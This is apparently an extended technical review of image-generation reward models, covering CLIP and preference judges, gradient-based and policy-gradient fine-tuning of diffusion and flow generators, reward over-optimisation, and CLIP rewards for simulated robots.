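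Larger systems built on CLIP also have this weakness. LLaVA, the judge that Black and colleagues used, takes its image features from a CLIP model, and its 7-billion-weight version fell from 97.5 to 58.4 per cent. A version with a larger language model fell only to 84.9 per cent. A generator trained against such a judge can write the answer into the picture. Black and colleagues saw this when they rewarded a generator for drawing the right number of animals.

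Training data explains part of the problem. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) points to captions that repeat words visible in the image, which directly reward a model for reading text. It also notes that OpenAI's CLIP models were used to filter LAION-2B, a public dataset of two billion image-caption pairs, and so influenced what many later CLIP models were trained on. Westerhoff and colleagues found that the same network design scored from 68.4 to 91.8 per cent on their photographs, depending on the training data.

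In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) reduced the effect of misleading lettering on CLIP without retraining it. Each of CLIP's layers has attention heads, which gather information from different patches of an image. Some heads in the last fifth of the layers were found to respond mainly to lettering. When the researchers stopped those heads from passing on information from the patches, average accuracy on four sets of misleading images rose from 45.6–57.7 per cent to 69.9–82.4 per cent. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 81.5 to 80.5 per cent. A version that blocks a head only when its output is unusually strong reduced that loss to about 0.2 points, but recovered slightly less accuracy on the misleading images. These tests all used existing images, and a generator trained against the modified CLIP might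 still produce lettering that the remaining heads respond to.

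## Preference models built on CLIP and its successors

A CLIP score measures how well an image matches its prompt, but users of image generators also care whether a hand has five fingers and whether the picture looks good. In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) ranked six generators by eye on 100 prompts from real users. CLIP scores put Stable Diffusion 1.4 first, although it came fourth in the human ranking. On individual pairs of images, CLIP scores matched the human choice only 54.8 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference* (2023) likewise found that existing measures poorly matched the choices users had made on a Discord channel.

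Researchers therefore began training judges on the choices themselves. The makers of a preference model train it once and then freeze it.

### The pairwise loss

The usual training data are pairs of images for the same prompt, with a record of which one somebody preferred. The model gives each image a score r, and a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 turns the difference into a probability:

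P(first image preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

If two images have equal scores, each has a predicted 50 per cent chance of being chosen. The higher-scoring image has a 73 per cent chance if the gap is 1 and an 88 per cent chance if the gap is 2. The loss is −log P, where P is the predicted probability of the choice the person made. With a gap of 1, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose the higher-scoring image and 1.31 if they chose the other. Training therefore raises the scores of preferred images relative to rejected ones.

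If 73 per cent of people prefer the first image, the average loss is lowest when that image scores 1 point higher than the second. If people split evenly, the loss is lowest when the scores are equal, whether most people have only a weak preference or two groups disagree strongly. As with CLIP's matching loss, the loss depends only on differences between scores, so raw scores from different judges are not comparable.

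### The LAION aesthetic predictor

The simplest of the widely used judges learned from ratings instead of pairs and ignores the prompt. Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-Aesthetics*, describes a model that takes CLIP's embedding of an image and computes a weighted sum of its numbers:

score = w · E_I(x) + b

Training left CLIP unchanged and fitted only w and b to predict people's ratings of images on a scale from 1 to 10. More complex networks predicted the ratings slightly better, but Schuhmann kept the linear one because he preferred the images it ranked highest.

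*The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) traced the ratings to three sources. About 256,000 photographs came from an English-language photography contest and had about 210 ratings each. Another 146,000 images were AI-generated, and 294 enthusiasts rated them, usually with one rating per image. Eighteen volunteers rated the remaining 27,000 images, which were logos. Contest voters judged how good a photograph was for a set theme, while the other raters judged each image on its own. But the training treated all the ratings as if they were on the same scale.

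The predictor favours a narrow range of styles. When Taylor and colleagues scored 81,444 artworks, 208 of 214 cityscapes and other works by Edouard Cortès reached 6.5, a common threshold for high quality. Only one of 762 works by Picasso did, and none of the 4,968 abstract paintings reached 6. Taylor and colleagues suggest that the many photographs in the training data may explain the preference for realism, but they did not retrain the predictor to check. Training a generator to raise this score would favour realistic scenes even when the prompt asks for something else.

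The predictor also influenced generators before anyone used it as a reward. According to Schuhmann, the first version of Stable Diffusion was trained on images the predictor had scored at 5 or higher. Developers have since become less open about their data. Taylor and colleagues note that the model card for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large lists only synthetic data and filtered public data.

### ImageReward, PickScore and HPS

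For ImageReward, Xu and colleagues hired annotators through a data company to rate images for fit to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, and then to rank the four to nine images made for each prompt. This gave 136,892 pairs of images to compare, from 8,878 prompts. The judge starts from BLIP, an image-text network. It combines the text and image features, and a small network computes the score from them. On the same data, a BLIP-based judge predicted 65.1 per cent of choices correctly and a CLIP-based one 63.0 per cent. Annotators agreed with one another only 65.3 per cent of the time, which left little room to predict one person's choice more accurately.

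For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) collected choices from people who wanted the pictures. Users of their web app typed a prompt, saw two images and either picked one or declared a tie. The app then replaced the rejected image with a new one. They fine-tuned a CLIP model on 583,747 of these choices to make PickScore, which took under an hour on eight processors. Like CLIP, PickScore measures the similarity between a text embedding and an image embedding, multiplied by a constant.

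PickScore predicted users' choices with 70.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 68.0 per cent for human experts and 56.8 per cent for random guessing, which earns partial credit on ties. The experts were friends and colleagues of the researchers and did not know what the users had in mind, so the result does not show that PickScore is better than people at judging pictures. Kirstain and colleagues also found that it sometimes gave a prettier image a higher score than one that followed the prompt more closely.

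The training data for the Human Preference Score (HPS) has grown with each version. *Human Preference Score v2* (2023) used 798,090 human choices to fine-tune CLIP. For *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) assembled 1.17 million comparisons, including images from newer generators and high-quality photographs. Between 9 and 19 annotators judged each pair, except for pairs from the image service Midjourney, which were labelled using its users' own selections. Of the annotated pairs, training used only those with more than 95 per cent confidence in the verdict, which leaves out many cases where tastes differ. Ma and colleagues also kept only the photographs that the older aesthetic predictor scored in the top 10 per cent of their category, so the selection reflects that model's preferences.

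HPSv3 replaces CLIP with Qwen2-VL-7B, a language model that can also process images. It also predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each score rather than a single number. If two images have means 1 apart and both standard deviations are 1, the predicted chance that people prefer the first is about 68 per cent, compared with 73 per cent if the standard deviations are ignored. Predicting the standard deviation added only 0.6 points to accuracy on the HPSv3 test set. Using a larger base model raised accuracy much more, from 63.5 per cent with CLIP to 66.3 per cent with a two-billion-weight Qwen model and 76.9 per cent with the seven-billion-weight one.

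### How often the judges predict people's choices

Ma and colleagues tested the judges on four sets of human choices. The table gives the percentage that each judge predicted correctly.

| Judge | ImageReward's test set | PickScore's | HPSv2's | HPSv3's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | 66.8 | 72.8 | 85.4 | 76.9 |
| HPSv2 | 65.7 | 63.8 | 83.3 | 65.3 |
| PickScore | 61.6 | 70.5 | 79.8 | 65.6 |
| ImageReward | 65.1 | 61.1 | 74.0 | 58.6 |
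| Aesthetic predictor | 57.4 | 56.8 | 76.8 | 59.9 |
| CLIP | 57.1 | 60.8 | 65.1 | 48.6 |

PickScore clearly beat HPSv2 on choices made by the users who supplied its training data, but lost to it on two of the other three sets, so part of what each model learned is specific to the people and images in its training data. HPSv3's large lead in the last column is also partly due to being tested on data similar to its training data.

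The aesthetic predictor's 76.8 per cent on the HPSv2 set is more surprising, because it never receives the prompt, yet it did better than ImageReward, which does. On that set, the appearance of the two images was usually enough to predict which one people chose, so a judge could score well while learning little about whether an image matches its prompt.

Ranking whole generators is easier than predicting single human choices, since errors on individual images tend to average out. Ma and colleagues found that generator rankings by HPSv3 had a rank correlation of 0.94 with human rankings, compared with 0.81 for PickScore and 0.30 for CLIP. But a generator in training receives scores for individual images, and the judges are much less reliable on those.

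### Judges that answer a question

A vision-language model can also score an image by answering a question about it. VQAScore is the probability that a frozen model answers "Yes" when asked whether the image shows what the prompt describes, and it requires no training on preferences. UnifiedReward is a model trained on both ratings and pairwise choices that writes out its rating. A later version, UnifiedReward-Think, reasons at length before it answers, but it was trained only to compare two images, and its ratings of single images were poor. Su and colleagues cite RewardDance, a 2025 system, in connection with the idea that a judge keeps more of the original language model's reasoning ability if it still works by predicting the next word.

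Su and colleagues compared these judges with the older ones on ImageReward's test set and on eight tests of visual understanding. Each item in the visual tests has one image and two texts, as in their tests of CLIP, so a judge gains no advantage from recognising the prettier picture. The table also gives the result for one of the eight, the position test WhatsUp.

| Judge | Human choices | Visual tests, average | Position test |
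|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 57.1 | 68.2 | 48.9 |
| PickScore | 61.6 | 63.8 | 50.6 |
| ImageReward | 65.1 | 68.5 | 52.0 |
| HPSv2 | 65.7 | 66.3 | 50.0 |
| HPSv3 | 66.8 | 76.5 | 85.9 |
| VQAScore | 56.8 | 79.2 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedReward | 60.0 | 77.2 | 74.9 |
| Qwen3-2B, before preference training | 55.3 | 85.4 | 91.2 |
| Qwen3-2B, after preference training | 66.3 | 78.4 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3-2B, preferences and CrossPairs | 66.3 | 85.3 | 92.2 |

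PickScore predicts human choices better than CLIP but does worse on the visual tests. Similarly, training Qwen3-2B on ImageReward's pairs raised its accuracy at predicting human choices by 11 points but lowered its visual understanding by 7 points. Su and colleagues report an even larger loss for HPSv3, but the Qwen3-2B test is cleaner because it compares the same model before and after training. Su and colleagues compared HPSv3 with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, while Ma and colleagues say they built it from the earlier Qwen2-VL-7B.

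### CrossPairs

Su and colleagues explain the loss by splitting a judge's score into two parts, one for how good the image looks regardless of the prompt and one for how well it fits the prompt. Suppose people prefer an image that scores 3 for looks to one that scores 1. If the judge gives both images zero for fit, their total scores still differ by 2, and the training loss is only 0.13. Training on this pair therefore does little to make the judge check what the images contain.

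Their remedy, CrossPairs, trains the judge on examples in the same format as the visual tests. Each example pairs one image with a right and a wrong description, so the 3 points for looks appear on both sides and cancel. A judge whose score doesn't depend on fit then has a gap of zero and a loss of 0.69, and it can reduce that loss only by learning to tell the descriptions apart. Su and colleagues made about 37,000 such pairs from existing datasets by swapping object colours, reversing "left" and "right", or changing a count by one, and mixed them with about 120,000 ordinary preference pairs.

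This restored almost all of the lost visual understanding without reducing accuracy in predicting human choices. Counting improved beyond the original model's level, but the score on another test of spatial relations fell from 78.9 to 74.5 per cent. Among the other remedies, updating fewer weights helped only slightly, and averaging the trained weights with the original ones did not help. Training the probability of "Yes" directly preserved most of the visual understanding but predicted about 2 per cent fewer choices correctly.

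The new judge also selected better images. When it picked the best of 50 images from the generator SD-Turbo, 64.5 per cent of its choices passed GenEval, compared with 62.4 per cent for the next-best judge. CrossPairs trains the judge on the skills that GenEval tests, so the gain may be smaller on ordinary prompts. The difference was easier to see when Su and colleagues used the judges to train generators. Given a prompt for a flat vector logo on a white background, the generator trained on HPSv3 produced a photorealistic portrait on black.

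### The penalty on detail

A judge can also mark an image down for showing more than the prompt mentions. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, trace this to CLIP's matching task. They treat the CLIP score as roughly

I(v;t) / √( I(t) × I(v) ),

where I(t) is the information in the text, I(v) is the information in the image and I(v;t) is what the two share. Suppose a prompt contains 4 units of information and two images both show all of it. If the plainer image contains 9 units in total, it scores 4/√36 = 0.67. If the richer one contains 16, it scores 4/√64 = 0.50. The formula is an analogy, since CLIP compares two learned vectors and does not measure information, but it predicts the right direction.

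To test the effect, Ba and colleagues generated images with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo from short prompts and from the same prompts after a language model had added detail.

| Judge | Images from short prompts | Images from detailed prompts |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.340 | 0.326 |
| BLIP | 0.831 | 0.757 |
| ImageReward | 0.955 | 0.914 |
| HPSv2 | 0.277 | 0.276 |
| PickScore | 22.034 | 22.012 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 6.555 | 6.780 |

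The drop is clear for CLIP and BLIP but tiny for PickScore and HPSv2. With PickScore's gap of 0.022, the pairwise formula predicts that people would prefer the plainer image 50.5 per cent of the time. In another test, PickScore ranked a detailed image above a Pick-a-Pic user's chosen image in 75.4 per cent of cases, compared with 52.8 per cent for CLIP. Ba and colleagues count the remaining cases as errors, but they ranked the detailed images first by design and did not collect votes on them.

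Their replacement, the image-contained-text (ICT) score, stops rewarding a closer match once the image shows what the text asks for:

C = min( CLIP score / θ, 1 )

If the threshold θ were 0.30, CLIP scores of 0.340 and 0.326 would both become 1, and the penalty would disappear. Ba and colleagues used this rule to label ordinary images, gave every detailed image a label of 1, and trained a copy of CLIP to predict the labels. They then trained a second model, called HP, to rank images by appearance alone. The combined reward is the product of the two models' scores.

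The combined judge always ranked the detailed images first, as it had been trained to do. On real users' choices between ordinary images it was right 66.4 per cent of the time, well below PickScore's 74.8. The better evidence for it comes from ten people who compared images for 300 prompts. They preferred a generator trained on the combined reward to the original in 67.3 per cent of comparisons, and to one trained on PickScore in 71.4 per cent. They also preferred a generator trained on HP alone to the original in 70.9 per cent of comparisons, but one trained on ICT alone in only 56.2 per cent, so the improvement seems to have come mostly from rewarding appearance and less from correcting the text match.

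## Two routes from the judge's score to the generator's weights

Researchers can use a preference model's score for an image to update the generator's weights in two ways. They can backpropagate the score's gradient through the image into the generator, as with perceptual losses. They can also generate many images and train the generator to make the high-scoring ones more likely, without using the judge's gradient. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same two options for flow-matching generators.

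### Sending the gradient back through the denoising steps

A diffusion model uses the same weights at every denoising step. The forward pass starts from pure noise x_T and produces a series of cleaner latents ending in x₀, which a decoder turns into a picture for the judge to score. A full backward pass goes through these stages in reverse and needs the features that the generator computed at every step. Storing them for 50 steps takes about 50 times as much memory as for one.

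ReFL, which Xu and colleagues published with ImageReward in 2023, needs much less memory because it backpropagates through only one generation step. Generation normally takes 40 steps. ReFL runs at least the first 30 without storing anything for the backward pass and stops at a random later step. The generator then predicts the finished image in one jump, ImageReward scores the prediction, and the gradient passes back through that step to the weights. Xu and colleagues chose this range after scoring such predictions throughout the process. All the scores were low during the first 15 steps, and ImageReward could reliably separate good images from bad ones only after about 30. They also kept the ordinary denoising loss on real images, because the generator otherwise overfitted quickly.

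DRaFT, from Clark and colleagues, began with the full backward pass through all 50 steps. Two techniques made it fit in memory. Gradient checkpointing stores only the input to each step and recomputes the features when the backward pass gets there, which saves memory but takes longer. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves a layer's original weight matrix W₀ unchanged and trains a small correction:

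h = W₀x + BAx

Here x is the layer's input, h is its output, and B and A are thin matrices. If W₀ is 1,000 by 1,000 and the inner dimension of BA is 8, training adjusts 16,000 numbers instead of a million.

The full backward pass gave the worst results. The table shows scores from HPSv2, the judge used in training, for Stable Diffusion 1.4 after 10,000 training steps.

| Denoising steps the gradient passes through | HPSv2 score |
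|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.2695 |
| All 50 | 0.3033 |
| Last 30 | 0.3116 |
| Last 10 | 0.3431 |
| Last 5 | 0.3500 |
| Last 1 | 0.3467 |
| Last 1, with extra noise samples (DRaFT-LV) | 0.3536 |
| One random late step (ReFL) | 0.3427 |

Exploding gradients are the likely cause. The backward pass multiplies the derivatives of successive steps together, so if every step enlarged the gradient by 20 per cent, 50 steps would enlarge it about 9,100 times. Clark and colleagues found that gradients grew with the number of steps. Capping their size helped the 50-step version but did not close the gap.

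Training with the gradient cut after one step still changes the other steps, since all the steps share the same weights. Clark and colleagues tested this by switching on the LoRA correction only near the end of generation. The images changed substantially only when it was active for at least the last 10 to 20 steps, so the training had altered many steps besides the one that supplied the gradient.

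DRaFT-LV adds a little fresh noise to the finished image, removes it again and adds the resulting gradient to the gradient from that last step. Doing this twice roughly doubled the speed of learning for about 10 per cent more computation. Xu and colleagues had reported that training on the last step alone was very unstable and gave bad results. Neither paper explains why last-step training worked for one group and not the other.

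### Deep reward supervision

Late steps mostly refine an image whose layout has already settled. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Reward Supervisions for Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, therefore looked for a cheap way to train the early steps too. Leaving out any random noise, a denoising step has the form

xₜ₋₁ = aₜ xₜ + bₜ ε_θ(xₜ, t),

where aₜ and bₜ are fixed numbers and ε_θ is the generator's noise prediction. The noisy image xₜ affects the result directly, through aₜ, and indirectly, because the prediction also depends on it. Their method, DRTune, treats the xₜ inside the prediction as a constant during the backward pass. The gradient then travels from step to step through multiplication by known numbers, without passing through the network each time. This prevents the explosion and lets DRTune train five evenly spaced steps out of 50 without storing features for the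 others. The price is an approximate gradient, which ignores how a change to an early step alters later predictions.

Wu and colleagues ran each method for two hours on four graphics processors. For the asymmetry column, they trained the generator to minimize asymmetry, the difference between an image and its mirror image.

| Method | HPSv2.1 (higher is better) | Aesthetic score (higher is better) | Asymmetry (lower is better) |
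|---|---|---|---|
| ReFL, last 20 steps | 39.43 | 9.91 | 0.733 |
| DRaFT-LV | 39.02 | 9.62 | 0.765 |
| DRaFT, last 10 steps | 37.62 | 8.32 | 0.725 |
| DRTune | 40.63 | 10.36 | 0.055 |

Only DRTune learned symmetry, which depends on the layout of the whole picture. Its lead on the preference judges was small. ReFL slightly outperformed DRaFT-LV, the reverse of Clark and colleagues' result. ReFL stops denoising early, so it fits more updates into a fixed time.

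The aesthetic predictor's score has no upper limit, and DRTune's average of 10.36 exceeds 10, the highest rating people could give. Wu and colleagues say that an over-optimised model can get a very high aesthetic score while its images look worse. They stopped training early for this reason when they used DRTune to train the larger generator SDXL on HPSv2.1. People preferred the result to the original SDXL in 69 per cent of comparisons, with the smallest margin for photographs.

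### DDPO: learning from the score alone

Some judges have no useful gradient. One reward for drawing the right number of objects is

r = 1 − |number drawn − number requested| / number requested.

If the prompt asks for four giraffes and the picture has three, the reward is 0.75. Changing a pixel slightly leaves the count at three, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. A similar problem arises when the judge writes a description of the image, as LLaVA did for Black and colleagues.

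Denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO), a method from 2023, treats denoising as a sequence of decisions. At each step the generator predicts a mean μ_θ for the next, slightly cleaner image, and the sampler adds random noise with variance σ². Every possible next image therefore has a known probability density. The judge scores only the finished image, x₀, and this score is written r(x₀).

Write p_θ(path) for the probability of a whole series of images from noise to finished picture. The average score is

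J = Σ p_θ(path) × r(x₀),

where the sum runs over all possible paths. The weights θ affect only the probabilities, so

∇J = Σ ∇p_θ(path) × r(x₀).

Nobody can add up every path, but the gradient of a logarithm is ∇log p = ∇p / p, so p × ∇log p can replace ∇p:

∇J = Σ p_θ(path) × ∇log p_θ(path) × r(x₀)

This is now an average over paths, which a sample of generated images can estimate. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

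∇J = average of [ r(x₀) × Σₜ ∇log p_θ(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, prompt) ]

This formula uses the judge's score but not its gradient. With normally distributed noise, each term in the sum is (xₜ₋₁ − μ_θ)/σ² multiplied by the gradient of μ_θ. A positive score therefore moves the predicted mean towards the image that the random noise produced, and a higher score moves it further.

Suppose an image has one pixel x, generated in one step with mean 0 and variance 1, and the judge's score is 0.5 + 0.1x. The correct gradient for the mean is 0.1. The estimate is the score times x, which is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 if the sampler draws x = 1 and 0.4 × (−1) = −0.4 if it draws x = −1. These average to 0.1, but each is far off. Subtracting the average score of 0.5 first gives 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 and −0.1 × (−1) = 0.1, so both estimates are correct. Real images have hundreds of thousands of numbers that vary at once, and the estimates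 stay noisy even after this subtraction.

DDPO can also make several updates from one batch of images. It multiplies each term by the ratio of the step's probability under the new weights to its probability under the old ones. This correction becomes inaccurate if the weights change too much, so DDPO clips the ratio to a narrow range around 1.

### What Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO changed

In May 2025 two groups brought group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm developed for language models, to image generators. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, and Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *DanceGRPO*, both generate several images for each prompt and score every image relative to its group:

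Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

An image with a positive advantage Aᵢ beat the group's average, and training makes the steps that produced it more likely. A negative advantage makes them less likely. For each step, the objective is to maximise

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A ),

where ρ is the ratio of the new probability to the old one and ε is a small number. If ε is 0.2 and the advantage is positive, raising ρ above 1.2 brings no further gain.

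Most recent generators use flow matching. Once the starting noise is fixed, ordinary sampling always follows the same path, so the steps have no useful probabilities. Both methods restore randomness by removing slightly more noise than usual at each step and then adding fresh noise, in amounts chosen to keep the distribution of images at every noise level the same. In Liu and colleagues' tests, too little added noise slowed learning and too much ruined the images.

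Most of the computation goes into generating images to score. Liu and colleagues cut the number of denoising steps during training from 40 to 10, which made training more than four times as fast without lowering the final reward. The finished generator still used 40 steps. Xue and colleagues skipped 40 per cent of the steps when updating the weights. They also gave all the images for a prompt the same starting noise, because different starting noise made video training unstable. They trained on more than 10,000 prompts. They wrote that earlier policy gradient methods became unstable beyond about 100, although Black and colleagues had used up to 398.

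Flow-GRPO worked very well with rewards that a program can check. Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with GenEval's scoring program, which relies on an object detector, as the reward. The model's GenEval score rose from 63 to 95 per cent. Some of the improvement carried over to prompts with more objects than the generator had seen in training. A generator trained on prompts for two to four objects drew five or six correctly 48 per cent of the time, up from 13 per cent before training.

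### Speed and final scores

When Clark and colleagues trained on the LAION aesthetic predictor, DRaFT was more than 200 times faster than DDPO, which needed 50,000 scored images to reach a score of 7.4. DRaFT uses the predictor's gradient, which gives a direction for each of the 786,432 numbers in a 512-by-512-pixel image, while DDPO uses only the score, a single number per image.

Xue and colleagues compared final scores on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They trained separate generators on HPSv2.1 and on the CLIP score, and the table shows each generator's score from the judge it was trained on. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the generator on pairs of better and worse images.

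| Method | Uses the judge's gradient | HPSv2.1 | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | 0.239 | 0.363 |
| DPO | No | 0.241 | 0.367 |
| DDPO | No | 0.297 | 0.381 |
| ReFL | Yes | 0.357 | 0.418 |
| DanceGRPO | No | 0.365 | 0.421 |

DDPO achieved about half of ReFL's gain on HPSv2.1, while DanceGRPO slightly exceeded it, so a policy gradient can reach scores as high as the judge's gradient can. The judge's gradient may still be much faster, since the table does not show how many images or how much time each method needed. But its memory use is a serious problem for video, and Xue and colleagues gave this as a reason to avoid ReFL there.

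Researchers can sometimes replace a judge that isn't differentiable with a version that is. JPEG compression is not normally differentiable, but Clark and colleagues wrote a differentiable version and used it to train generators to make images that compress well. It is harder to write differentiable versions of judges that count objects or read the lettering in a picture.

### Does the judge's gradient make exploitation easier?

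The gradient gives the direction in which to nudge each pixel to raise a CLIP score without visibly changing the image, whereas random trials would almost never get all the directions right. Clark and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained a generator to draw animals such as mice that ResNet-50 would label "cat". The animals mostly kept their own shapes but acquired cat-like textures, because the classifier relies heavily on texture.

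However, training on scores alone also leads to exploitation of the judge. When Liu and colleagues trained on GenEval without a KL penalty, the GenEval score still reached 95 per cent, but the rating from DeQA, a model that judges image quality, fell from 4.07 to 2.77, and ImageReward's average fell from 0.87 to 0.44. With the penalty, DeQA's rating stayed at 4.01 and ImageReward's average rose. Training on PickScore without the penalty left the quality ratings intact, but the model produced nearly identical pictures from different starting noise. Clark and colleagues had seen the same loss of variety when training with gradients.

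Xue and colleagues, who normally leave out the KL penalty, trained the generator FLUX on HPSv2.1 alone. Its HPSv2.1 score rose from 0.304 to 0.372, while its CLIP score fell from 0.405 to 0.376 and its GenEval score from 0.659 to 0.561. They describe images from this kind of training as "oily". Training on the same judge had raised Stable Diffusion 1.4's GenEval score from 0.421 to 0.521, but FLUX was better at following prompts to begin with and had more of that ability to lose. The damage therefore depends on the generator as well as on the judge and the training method.

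Training on a judge's gradient can do more than exploit the judge. When Clark and colleagues trained a generator on PickScore, its HPSv2 score also rose, from 0.2695 to 0.2870, about a fifth of the gain from training on HPSv2 directly. But both judges are fine-tuned CLIP models, so they may share some errors.

The evidence shows that withholding the gradient does not prevent over-optimisation against a judge. It does not settle whether using the gradient damages the images more for the same rise in score. A fair test would train one generator on one judge by both methods, stop both runs at the same score, and ask people to compare the images. Xue and colleagues' comparison comes close, but its scores come only from the judges used in training. The speed results do suggest that a gradient method will reach over-optimisation after fewer images.

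### How group normalisation magnifies small differences

Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives GRPO a weakness of its own. Suppose a judge scores four images for each of two prompts.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for prompt A | 0.281 | 0.283 | 0.279 | 0.281 | 0.00141 |
| Scores for prompt B | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.141 |
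| Advantages for both prompts | 0 | 1.41 | −1.41 | 0 | |

The differences for prompt B are 100 times larger, but the advantages are the same. If these are CLIP scores and the multiplier in CLIP's matching loss is 100, a gap of 0.002 means that CLIP gives the second image a 55 per cent chance of being a better match than the first. For prompt B, that chance is nearly 100 per cent. Training still raises the probability of the second image equally strongly for both prompts. If the gap for prompt A is only noise, the update teaches the generator nothing useful. If the gap comes from a small bias in the judge, repeated updates build that bias into the generator.

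Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping*, linked this weakness to commonly used judges. In their examples, CLIP and HPSv2.1 give very similar scores to different images made from the same prompt, so the standard deviation is often tiny. They also proved that the normalisation gives a biased estimate of the true advantage, exaggerating it most where the scores vary least. Their evidence for the narrow range of scores comes from illustrative groups of images, not a survey of many prompts.

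Their correction, published in May 2026, starts from the plain difference Δr between an image's score and the group's average, and raises its size to a power:

A = sign(Δr) × |Δr|^(1+γ)

A difference of 0.2 gets 100 times the weight of a difference of 0.002 when γ = 0, and 10,000 times the weight when γ = 1. The method then uses the standard deviation of the whole batch, which covers many prompts, to keep the updates a reasonable size. A prompt whose images all score nearly the same no longer gets a full-sized update.

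Sun and colleagues compared this with DanceGRPO, training on HPSv2.1 and CLIP scores together. UniGenBench++ is a broad test of how well images match their prompts.

| Test | Original generator | DanceGRPO | With the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, GenEval | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| FLUX, GenEval | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| FLUX, UniGenBench++, short prompts | 61.08 | 60.64 | 62.60 |
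| FLUX, UniGenBench++, long prompts | 69.22 | 65.72 | 68.32 |

The correction prevented most of the damage to FLUX. On long prompts, though, the corrected generator was still worse than the original, which Sun and colleagues attribute to the short prompts in their training data. Both methods also made FLUX worse at writing legible text in images.

Normalisation is unlikely to be the only reason for DanceGRPO's poor result. When Xue and colleagues trained FLUX on the same two judges, its GenEval score rose to 0.687. They selected their own prompts, while Sun and colleagues used a public set, so the choice of prompts may matter as much as the formula. The comparison also changes the power and the normalisation together, so it cannot separate their effects.

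### What researchers use now

According to Xue and colleagues, commercial-scale generators relied mostly on DPO and ReFL when *DanceGRPO* appeared, because earlier policy gradient methods were unstable. That has changed quickly, and *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) reports rapid growth in research around Flow-GRPO since mid-2025, with applications to video, speech, three-dimensional objects and robot control. ReFL, DRaFT and DDPO remain useful mainly for understanding the newer methods and comparing against them.

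Much recent work tries to use each score better. *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that Flow-GRPO gives every denoising step of an image the same advantage. The paper instead optimises the steps in chunks. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) tries to credit each step for its own contribution. *OP-GRPO* (2026) saves computation by learning from images from earlier versions of the generator.

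Newer methods, such as DiffusionNFT and Advantage Weighted Matching, train the generator without tracking the path. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* that these methods generate finished images, score them, add fresh noise to them and train the generator to remove it. High-scoring images count for more in this training than low-scoring ones. The generator doesn't need to store its intermediate steps, and the estimates are less noisy than Flow-GRPO's, so training is faster. But these methods measure progress against a reference copy of the generator that they keep updating. If the copy follows the generator too closely, both can drift far from the original, which can make exploitation worse.

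Zhu and colleagues' own method starts from the formula for the best generator under a KL penalty of strength β:

r(x) = β log( p_best(x) / p_reference(x) ) + a constant for the prompt

The constant is too hard to compute, but it is the same for every image made from one prompt, so subtracting the group's average from both sides removes it. Training can then match the remaining differences. Zhu and colleagues also divide the scores by the group's standard deviation beforehand, which isn't needed to remove the constant, so the problem that Sun and colleagues identified could return with a judge such as CLIP. Zhu and colleagues trained on GenEval and text-reading rewards, where one missing object or misspelt word changes the score by far more than the small gaps between CLIP scores.

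## CLIP as the reward for simulated robots

CLIP can also guide the training of a policy, a network that chooses a robot's next movement, as long as a simulator can render the robot. After each movement, CLIP compares the rendered image with a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", and the resulting score is the reward for that step.

A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to maximize total reward over the coming steps. Like DDPO, it uses only CLIP's score, not its gradient. Because the policy moves joints and cannot set individual pixels, it cannot produce most of the invisible patterns that raise CLIP scores in generated images, but it can still produce poses that CLIP scores too highly.

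### Goal-baseline regularisation

The CLIP score depends on everything in the picture, including the floor and the lighting. To reduce the influence of such details, Rocamonde and colleagues add a second sentence that describes the scene without the goal, such as "a humanoid robot". Write s for CLIP's embedding of the image, g for the goal sentence and b for the baseline sentence, all scaled to length 1. The reward becomes

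R = 1 − ½ ‖ α proj(s) + (1 − α) s − g ‖²,

where proj(s) is the point closest to s on the straight line through b and g. If α is 0, this is the ordinary CLIP score.

The gap between s and g has a part p along the line and a part q at right angles to it. In these terms the formula is

R = 1 − ½ [ p² + (1 − α)² q² ].

Distance along the line always counts in full, and α controls how much distance away from the line counts. Suppose one image shows a kneeling robot on an odd-looking floor and another shows a standing robot on a realistic floor.

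| Image | p | q | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kneeling, odd floor | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.26 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Standing, realistic floor | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.88 |

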